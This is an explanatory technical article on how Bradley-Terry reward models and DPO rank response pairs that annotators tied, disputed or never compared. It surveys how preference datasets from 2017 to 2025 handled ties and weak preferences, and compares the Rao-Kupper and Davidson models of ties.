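# How reward models rank responses that people tied, disputed or never compared

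## How scattered judgments become a complete ranking

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. After training on many thousands of these judgments, the network can predict fairly well which of two responses people will choose. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

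Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. But people compare only a small fraction of the responses a language model can write. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses to each, for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The resulting reward model gives any text a score, so it ranks every pair of responses to a prompt whose scores differ, including pairs that people never compared, called equal or disagreed about.

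### From comparisons to scores

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a GPT-3 language model with 6 billion parameters. They removed its last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in a layer that outputs a single number. To connect that number to human choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that remains the standard choice. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

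$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and its only input here is the score difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

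Suppose a person chose $y_w$ (the winner) over $y_l$ (the loser). The loss on that comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when the winner is two points behind. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Ouyang and colleagues used every pair from each ranking, which gives six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine.

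The formula also links different pairs, because odds multiply along a chain. If the model gives A odds of 3 to 1 over B, and B odds of 3 to 1 over C, it must give A odds of 9 to 1 over C, whether or not anyone compared A with C. This inference is reasonable when people's preferences have this structure. When preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce them.

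A single score per response predicts people's choices fairly well on the pairs they judge. In a test that split the InstructGPT labelers into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Such a test needs a human answer to check against, so it cannot cover pairs that have none.

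### How the scores steer a language model

In RLHF proper, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, in the InstructGPT work one with the name PPO, makes high-scoring responses more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well and that resembles nothing the annotators ever read. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting:

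$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that developers would like to stay close to the starting model's style.

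This problem has an exact solution, in which $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, so small score differences can have large effects. Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. At that value, a score difference of 0.1, which corresponds to only a 52.5% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. PPO only approximates the optimal policy, so this factor is an idealised figure that shows the direction and rough size of the effect.

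Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The language model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that picking the good response requires only the order of the scores. Any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same pick, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

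Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from another. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

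$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In DPO, the quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. A language model assigns some probability to every text, so DPO also scores every response and ranks every pair.

### Four replies and six rankings

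Human judgments usually fall short of a complete ranking. A partial order is a set of "better than" relations in which nothing is better than itself, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It may leave some pairs unranked. A completion of a partial order keeps all of its relations and orders the remaining pairs to produce a single ranking of everything.

Take one prompt and four replies to it. An annotator judges A better than B, and C better than D. Asked about A and C, the annotator cannot say. Nobody ever shows the annotator the other three pairs, which are A and D, B and C, and B and D. Four replies can stand in 24 orders. Half of these have A above B, and half of that half also have C above D, which leaves six completions:

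- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

All six respect everything the annotator said. They differ about which reply is best, and they differ about which is worst.

Suppose the developers leave out the answer about A and C, since it names no winner. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\log\sigma(r_C-r_D).$$

Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B changes neither $r_A-r_B$ nor $r_C-r_D$, so the loss stays the same. Subtracting 10 doesn't change the loss either.

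| Change to A and B | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | $r_C$ | $r_D$ | Ranking | Predicted chance that B beats C | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | A, C, B, D | 27% | 0.25 |
| add 10 | 12 | 10 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C, D | 99.99% | 0.25 |
| subtract 10 | −8 | −10 | 1 | −1 | C, D, A, B | 0.002% | 0.25 |

The reward model can put the probability that B beats C near 1 or near 0 and fit the data equally well. At $\beta = 1$, adding 10 to the rewards of A and B multiplies the optimal language model's odds of producing A rather than C by about 22,000. DPO also leaves these odds undetermined. Doubling the language model's probabilities for A and B, and reducing those for C and D by the same factor to compensate, does not change the DPO loss on these two comparisons.

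Something other than the data must determine how A and B rank against C and D. If the four scores could be adjusted independently, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that reduces the loss) would raise $r_A$ and lower $r_B$ by equal amounts. The midpoint between A and B would then keep the position relative to C and D that it had before training. A real reward model computes its scores from the text with one shared set of weights, so judgments about other responses also change the scores of A and B, through the features they have in common.

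Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two that someone has compared. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates the classical result that comparisons can determine Bradley-Terry scores if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that lines lead from any dot to any other. Even then, all the scores can shift up or down by the same amount. The graph for the four replies has two separate pieces, one with A and B and one with C and D.

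Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a matching conclusion for models that score text. They show that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent a scoring function that fits people's probabilities, training with unlimited data recovers those probabilities for the pairs that appear. The guarantee does not cover pairs that never appear, because their weight is zero.

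### One judgment pushes without limit

The pairs that people did judge have a difficulty of their own, which concerns how far apart the two scores should be. Write $\Delta$ for the score difference $r_A-r_B$ after a single judgment that A is better. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

which is negative for every value of $\Delta$. Widening the gap always reduces the loss a little more, and no finite difference is best. The push weakens quickly, though. If two free scores start out equal and follow the slope continuously, the difference after training time $t$ satisfies $\Delta+e^{\Delta}=2t+1$. It reaches 2.9 at $t=10$, 5.3 at $t=100$ and 7.6 at $t=1{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 points, for ever.

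A single answer is weak evidence that people would almost always prefer the same reply. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a reply that 80% of people would prefer. With few data points, every recorded answer can easily favour it. Three independent annotators would all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3=0.51$), and a lone annotator's answer always favours one reply entirely. The loss then calls for an infinite score difference, although the true 80% preference corresponds to a difference of 1.4. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that the usual loss sets the same target of 100% even when a response is only marginally better, and the label does not record how close the choice was.

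More comparisons help only if the results are mixed. The score of a reply that never loses keeps rising, however many opponents it has met. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that the best-fitting probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce. Finite best-fitting scores require a chain of wins from every item to every other. Among the four replies, B never wins, so the condition fails.

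Developers limit the score difference by stopping training early or by penalising large values. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for a single pass over the data, because further passes quickly made it worse on comparisons held back for testing. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% but does not cap the score difference. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the tendency of predicted probabilities to approach 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a KL term to keep the optimum finite.

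All of these measures keep the scores finite, but they also determine how far apart the scores end up. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ added to the loss on the single judgment, the score difference $\Delta$ settles at 1.6 for $\lambda=0.1$ (a predicted preference of 84%), 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ (97%), and 5.2 for $\lambda=0.001$ (99.5%). The annotator's answer is the same in all three cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that this kind of underfitting is part of why standard RLHF holds up in practice, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the separate reward model.

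### One number for four situations

A reward model can express a near-tie. Its ranking is strict only because two real-valued scores are almost never exactly equal, apart from rounding. A score difference of 0.01 predicts that the higher-scoring response will be preferred 50.25% of the time, so for most purposes the two are equally likely to win. Best-of-n selection ignores how small the difference is, and RLHF with a small $\beta$ magnifies it.

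The score difference cannot show why two responses scored closely. A pair of responses in a preference dataset can lack a clear winner for four reasons.

**Indifference** is the judgment that two responses are equally good, which equal scores represent correctly. If the annotator who could not choose between A and C meant that they were equal, that settles two of the three unjudged pairs. A must be better than D because C is, and C must be better than B because A is. The order of B and D is still undetermined.

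**Incomparability** is the judgment that two responses are not equally good, but neither is better. One might be kinder and the other more accurate, with no fixed way to weigh kindness against accuracy. Correcting a typing error in one of two equally good replies makes it the better one, but if the replies are incomparable, the annotator may still be unable to choose after the correction. If A and C are incomparable, nothing follows about A and D or about B and C, and all six rankings remain possible. Giving A and C equal scores would still place A above D, which the annotator never said.

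**Disagreement** arises when different people give different answers, though each may answer without hesitation. An even split between A and C pulls their scores together, just as indifference would. A seven-to-three split in favour of A pulls the difference between their scores towards 0.85, the same value that fits one person who picks A seven times in ten. According to Sun and colleagues, this makes sense if each response has one true utility and annotators differ only by personal biases that follow a logistic distribution around it. Zhao objects that real disagreement also comes from culture, expertise and context, and that a majority label may hide serious harm to a minority.

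**No judgment** describes A and D, and nearly every pair of responses a language model could produce. If people later compared such a pair, the result could be a clear preference or any of the other three situations. The score difference can be anything, as the table shows, and a large one looks the same whether the pair was never compared or received a hundred unanimous answers.

Some statistical models add a separate probability for a tie, and some annotation forms offer "incomparable" as an answer. The standard reward model has neither, so if it gives A and C scores that differ by 0.05, readers cannot tell from the difference alone whether annotators found the replies equal, could not compare them, split evenly or never saw them side by side.

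## What datasets did with "equal" and "cannot compare"

Reward models learn only from the annotators' answers that reach the training set. Developers choose which answers annotators may give and, afterwards, which ones to keep. Either choice can exclude a tie or a "cannot compare" before the reward model is trained.

### Two buttons in 2017

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not language models. Their annotators watched two video clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and averaged three to five seconds per answer. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them.

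A usable answer went into the database as two weights, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that add up to one. A preference put all the weight on the chosen clip, and "equally good" put half on each. The loss on a comparison was

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mu_1\log P(1\succ 2)-\mu_2\log P(2\succ 1),$$

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when one clip has all the weight. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a half-and-half label gives this loss a slope of $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference. The slope is zero only at $\Delta=0$, so an "equal" answer pulls the two scores together and has a definite best value, which a single preference lacks. A "cannot compare" answer received no weights at all. The team left it out of the database, and from then on nothing distinguished that pair from one nobody had watched.

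The instructions told annotators to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The Atari instructions asked them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. For a task about keeping a pendulum upright, the instructions told annotators to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen. So "can't tell" mostly meant that the annotator lacked information. It rarely meant that the annotator had judged two outcomes to be good in ways nobody can weigh against each other, because the instructions often set out in advance which quality mattered more. For example, a hopping robot was to be judged mainly on how well it moved to the right, and on its height only if the two clips were roughly tied on that.

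Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some errors however obvious the right answer is. This assumption reduces the effect of ties as well as preferences. It keeps the loss on an "equal" answer from ever exceeding 1.52, and a single "equal" on a pair whose scores are already far apart hardly changes those scores. Without the assumption, the loss reaches about 5 at a score difference of 10 and keeps growing as the difference increases.

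In some experiments, a program replaced the human and compared clips using the game's true score. In games where points are rare, two short clips often contained none, and the program labeled them equal. According to a footnote, such ties "still provide significant information" as long as they are not too common. The footnote cites no measurement, but the condition makes sense because a reward model could fit a dataset of only ties perfectly by giving every clip the same score.

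### From video clips to text

Early language-model work removed both options. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) picked the best of four outputs, which settles three of the six pairs but leaves the other three outputs unranked against one another. The researchers admitted that similar outputs have no unambiguous right answer. They themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

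*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) restored ties as an option. To train an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, the team had annotators rate pairs of answers on five grades, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". Training merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties the half-and-half label used in 2017. Annotators could also flag a question that made no sense or should not be answered, and skip the comparison. Late in the project, the team removed these flags because it felt that annotators overused them.

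A few months later, the developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT instead dropped every tied pair from the reward model's training data. Their labelers had ranked several outputs at once, in an interface that encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. The instructions for a different task, evaluating the finished models, show how much a tie could cover. If two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers had to ask which was more likely to harm a user, and mark a tie if that was unclear. Such a case sounds more like incomparability than equality, but the instructions used a tie for both.

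*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind Anthropic's early assistants. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose one of two replies to continue with. They could indicate how strongly they preferred it. The team dropped comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and treated the rest as wins of equal weight, with no ties. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply about as often as the score difference predicted. The test pairs had passed through the same filter, so this finding does not cover pairs on which people had only the weakest preference.

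### Meta keeps the unsure answers, then drops them

Meta's annotators had to name a winner and then grade their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in this way and used the grades to set a margin $m$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

The developers tried two sets of margins. The larger set used 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and the smaller used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, a winner that leads by three points still has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. An "unsure" answer had a margin of 0, which gives the standard loss with no margin. An annotator who had no idea which reply was better therefore still produced a winner, and widening the gap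 between the two scores always lowered the loss for that pair.

The reward model could hardly predict the annotator's choice when it was marked "negligibly better / unsure". On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the final helpfulness model agreed with the annotator on 54.7% of those pairs, compared with 60.9% for "slightly better", 67.5% for "better" and 80.7% for "significantly better". In a separate test, large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but barely changed it on "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, where it went from 54.5% to 54.3%. The large margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

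Annotators chose the unsure grade more often as the project went on. Meta collected its data in 14 weekly batches and used better chat models to write the replies over time, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good replies. The batches also grew, and the last four contain 55% of all the comparisons, so much of the dataset comes from the weeks when near-ties were most frequent.

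For Llama 3, Meta again collected four grades but trained only on pairs given the top two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes discarding pairs with similar responses, which Llama 2's developers would have trained on as a win for one side. Meta also removed the margin, which had helped less as the data grew.

### Filtering in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter in unusual detail, with figures for its main steps. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses for this Nvidia dataset. They chose from six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless, such as two wrong answers about the time in Singapore.

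The guidelines ranked following the instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and required annotators to favour the higher criterion in any trade-off. If two responses were tied in every other respect, annotators had to prefer the shorter one.

The team excluded the "neither valid" answers and kept the three most similar grades for each pair. It discarded pairs whose three grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. It then averaged the three grades, rounded to a whole number, and discarded pairs that came to zero. This removed another 22% and left 7,118 pairs.

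These steps keep a pair with three grades only if all three favour the same response. Because the scale has no zero, three grades that lie within two points of each other but favour different responses must be a mixture of −1 and 1, and their average always rounds to zero. So if a pair with three grades is dropped at the last step, two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

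Strong dissent could be even harder to see in the overall label. If five annotators had answered 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, the three most similar grades would all be 2. The pair would enter the dataset as "better", and the label would not show that two people had found the other response much better.

Agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.84 after the first cut and to 0.88 after the second. Wang and colleagues take this rise as a sign of reliable data, but removing the answers that disagree has to raise agreement, so the figures don't show whether the remaining labels are closer to what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) re-examined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 to study the disagreements that averaging hides.

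### Practice in 2025

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied much the same procedure to the work of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The developers removed any sample that received even one "neither valid" answer. They also excluded widely spread grades because they suspected that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Some samples have an overall preference of 0, which the dataset labels "A = B". The developers say these zeros arise because some annotators slightly preferred A and others slightly preferred B, so the label reflects disagreement rather than indifference.

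According to the 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to discard the grades and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Some teams have used the strength of a preference to improve training, but this has not become standard.

Language models also judge some responses, and their instructions can blur the categories further. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *ELSPR* (2025) both include a prompt in which "D" means either that two outputs are of equal quality or that the judge cannot decide which is better, whereas the 2017 form had a separate button for each.

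Other datasets score each response separately, which produces many near-ties. In the model-scored data of *AIR* (2025), on a scale from 0 to 9, score differences of 0 and 1 were the most common. Developers who select pairs by score difference must decide how to treat small differences, and the available measures can disagree. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares the difference between a reward model's scores with the difference between the language model's implicit rewards. In one of its examples, both differences are small, and the pair rates as low quality by the first measure and high quality by the second. In another, both differences are large and the ratings are reversed.

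The table sets the human-labelled datasets side by side. The last column gives the share of the data affected where the developers published it.

| Source | Answers annotators could give | Treatment of weak, tied or missing preferences | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | prefer one, equally good, cannot compare | "equal" became half-and-half; "cannot compare" left out | — |
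| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | best of four | no tie available | — |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | five grades including "Equally good" | ties became half-and-half | — |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | ranking with ties | ties dropped | — |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | a choice with a strength | weakest grade dropped, no ties | — |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | forced choice, four grades down to "unsure" | kept as wins; margin of 0 for "unsure" | rose over 14 batches |
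| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | four grades | only the top two kept | — |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | six grades without a zero, or "neither valid" | wide spreads and zero averages dropped | 10%, then 22% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | graded preference, or "neither valid" | wide spreads dropped; opposed slight preferences labelled "A = B" | — |

### Why developers force a choice

Wang and colleagues wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, reasoning that people who have to name a winner will look harder at small differences. The 2017 warning against "can't tell" and the flags that Nakano and colleagues withdrew suggest that other teams had a similar worry. These are developers' impressions of how annotators behaved, and they do not show that the answers the teams got instead were good.

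HelpSteer2's annotators compared responses in pairs and also rated each one separately on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret, because annotators who follow a rule to prefer the shorter answer will also agree with one another. Wang and colleagues cite survey research in which forced rankings separated people's preferences better than ratings did. Some of the written justifications that named no winner stated that the responses were equal, an answer the form did not allow.

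Meta's accuracy figures are the best evidence for dropping weak preferences. On pairs graded unsure, the reward model predicts the preferred response 54.7% of the time, little better than chance, and *Llama 2* reports that people also agree with one another less on similar pairs. But the figures would look the same if many of these pairs had no better response. That is a good reason not to record a winner, but it doesn't justify dropping the pair instead of recording a tie.

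Discarding the strength of a preference can also make a reward model less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs with and without grades of preference strength, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one response is known to be better. Multiplying the loss on each pair by its grade raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7. Using the grades as margins, as Llama 2 did, left the score at 91.5.

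The work needed for each comparison also varies greatly. Nakano and colleagues' annotators checked claims against references and took about ten minutes per comparison, so their 21,500 comparisons represent some 3,600 hours of work. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions. They hoped that a diverse dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good a use of money as a smaller dataset with more checking, though Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. HelpSteer2 took the smaller, more carefully checked approach, with at least three annotators for most pairs. It discarded three pairs in ten, so each remaining pair required more than four judgments on average. Forcing annotators to choose makes every answer usable, but much of the work saved is lost if a filter later discards the close calls.

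Filters can also remove useful data. Llama 3's developers found this with code training data that had no preference pairs. They kept only samples that a model had given full marks for correctness and style, and benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. They had to revise some of the hardest examples until the examples passed the filter. A filter on preference strength could plausibly also remove too many difficult questions, because good answers to them are often hard to tell apart.

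### What happens to a near-tie

Suppose ten people compare replies A and B. Four clearly prefer A, one clearly prefers B, and five find them equal. Different ways of handling those five answers lead to quite different reward models.

| Rule for the five "equal" answers | Share of the labels that favour A | Best-fitting score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| half to each reply | 65% | 0.62 |
| drop them | 80% | 1.39 |
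| force a choice, and people pick at random | 65% on average | about 0.62 |
| force a choice, shorter reply wins, A is shorter | 90% | 2.20 |
| force a choice, shorter reply wins, B is shorter | 40% | −0.41 |

Dropping the ties more than doubles the score difference. Forcing a choice does no harm on average if people pick at random, but it adds noise, which is considerable with one label per pair. If people follow a tie-breaking rule, the rule can decide which reply ranks higher. Here, most of those who had a preference favoured A, but B still wins if it is shorter and people break ties by choosing the shorter reply.

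The second row also applies if the five people say they cannot compare the replies and the developers leave those answers out. The reward model then predicts that four in five people will prefer A, even though half of those asked would not rank the two. The half-and-half label keeps more of what people said, but it still doesn't distinguish indifference from an even split.

Filtering by preference strength disproportionately removes pairs of good responses, because better language models write more pairs that people can barely tell apart, as happened in Meta's batches. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses scored highly, partly because such pairs were rare in the data and close in quality. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, so the reward model has to make its finest distinctions among the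 responses for which the filter leaves the fewest human judgments.

Researchers who later wanted to study ties had to use models to identify them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which tests how tied pairs affect training, used a reward model to find summaries of similar quality. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) cites a lack of human-labelled datasets with ties and used language models to look for them in Anthropic's data. Among more than 160,000 comparisons, a Llama model marked 847 as ties and a Qwen model marked 3,553. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already marked which choices they found close, but the team removed those comparisons before releasing the data.

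## Tied pairs: dropped, forced or modelled

Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability, adding one parameter that sets how common ties are. The two extensions predict fairly similar answers from annotators. They differ more in what happens to the scores when developers drop ties or make annotators pick a winner.

### Two models of a tie

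Rao and Kupper reasoned that people cannot express a real preference when a difference is too small for them to notice. One way to read the Bradley-Terry model is that an annotator perceives the true score difference $\Delta$ plus some random noise, drawn from a logistic distribution, and picks the first response whenever the total is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$. The annotator picks the first response if the total is above $\alpha$, picks the second if it is below $-\alpha$, and declares a tie in between:

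$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(2\succ 1)=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=\sigma(\Delta+\alpha)-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha).$$

Papers usually write the threshold $\alpha$ as $\nu=e^{\alpha}$. Two equally good responses then tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. Setting $\nu=1$ gives the Bradley-Terry model, and setting $\nu=3$ ($\alpha\approx1.10$) makes equally good responses tie half the time.

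Davidson wanted to keep a property that the threshold destroys. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the first response beats the second are exactly $e^{\Delta}$. An axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce requires these odds to hold even when people can also declare a tie. Davidson kept the odds and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product):

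$$\frac{P(1\succ 2)}{P(2\succ 1)}=e^{\Delta},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu\sqrt{P(1\succ 2)\,P(2\succ 1)}.$$

The three probabilities must add up to one, which gives

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}.$$

Here $\nu=0$ gives back the Bradley-Terry model, and $\nu=1$ makes equal responses tie half the time.

At $\nu=1$ the Davidson formulas simplify to

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma(\Delta/2)^2,\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\Delta/2),\qquad P(2\succ 1)=\sigma(-\Delta/2)^2.$$

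These are the chances of winning both, one or neither of two independent Bradley-Terry contests with half the score difference. Apart from a constant, the Davidson loss at a score difference of $\Delta$ is twice the loss at $\Delta/2$ under the half-and-half label that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. A team that labels ties half-and-half is therefore fitting a proper model of ties, with the scores on a different scale.

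### One true difference, four fitted ones

Suppose two replies have a true score difference of 1, and replies with equal scores would tie half the time. The table shows how a large group of annotators would answer under each model, and the score difference that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from those answers.

| | Rao-Kupper, $\nu=3$ | Davidson, $\nu=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
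| Better reply wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Worse reply wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Learned difference if developers drop ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Learned difference if a coin flip settles ties | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Dropping the ties under Rao-Kupper leaves 47.5 wins for every 10.9 losses, or odds of 4.35 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.47. This overstates the gap between the replies because the close calls have been removed. Under Davidson, dropping the ties does not distort the gap, because the odds of winning versus losing don't depend on them. If a coin flip splits the ties evenly instead, the better reply wins 68% of the time under Rao-Kupper and 62% under Davidson, and both figures understate the gap.

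The better reply keeps the higher score in all four cases. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, suggest that how ties are handled can have very little effect on rankings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a correlation of 0.999 between their main ratings of the models and ratings calculated without ties. But Arena has well over a million votes on a little over a hundred models, whereas a preference dataset often has only one judgment for each pair of replies.

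When comparisons are sparse, the treatment of ties can reverse the order of two replies that nobody compared. Suppose four replies have true scores of 2.00 for X, 1.95 for Y, 0.95 for W and 0 for Z. Many annotators compare X with Z, Y with W, and W with Z. Their choices follow the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu=3$, and the developers drop the ties. The learned difference between X and Z is 2.80. The learned differences are 1.47 between Y and W and 1.40 between W and Z, which puts Y 2.87 above Z and therefore above X, although X is the better reply. Dropping ties exaggerates small differences by a larger factor than big ones, so several small differences can add up to more than a single large one that should exceed their sum. This cannot happen under Davidson's model with $\nu=1$, where dropping ties leaves every difference unchanged and breaking them by coin flip halves every difference.

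### How far coin flips shrink the scores

Stretching or shrinking a score difference doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it does affect a policy trained against the scores. At $\beta=0.1$, the true difference of 1 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the better reply rather than the worse one by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000. The four learned differences in the table give factors of 2.4 million, 22,000, 2,200 and 148.

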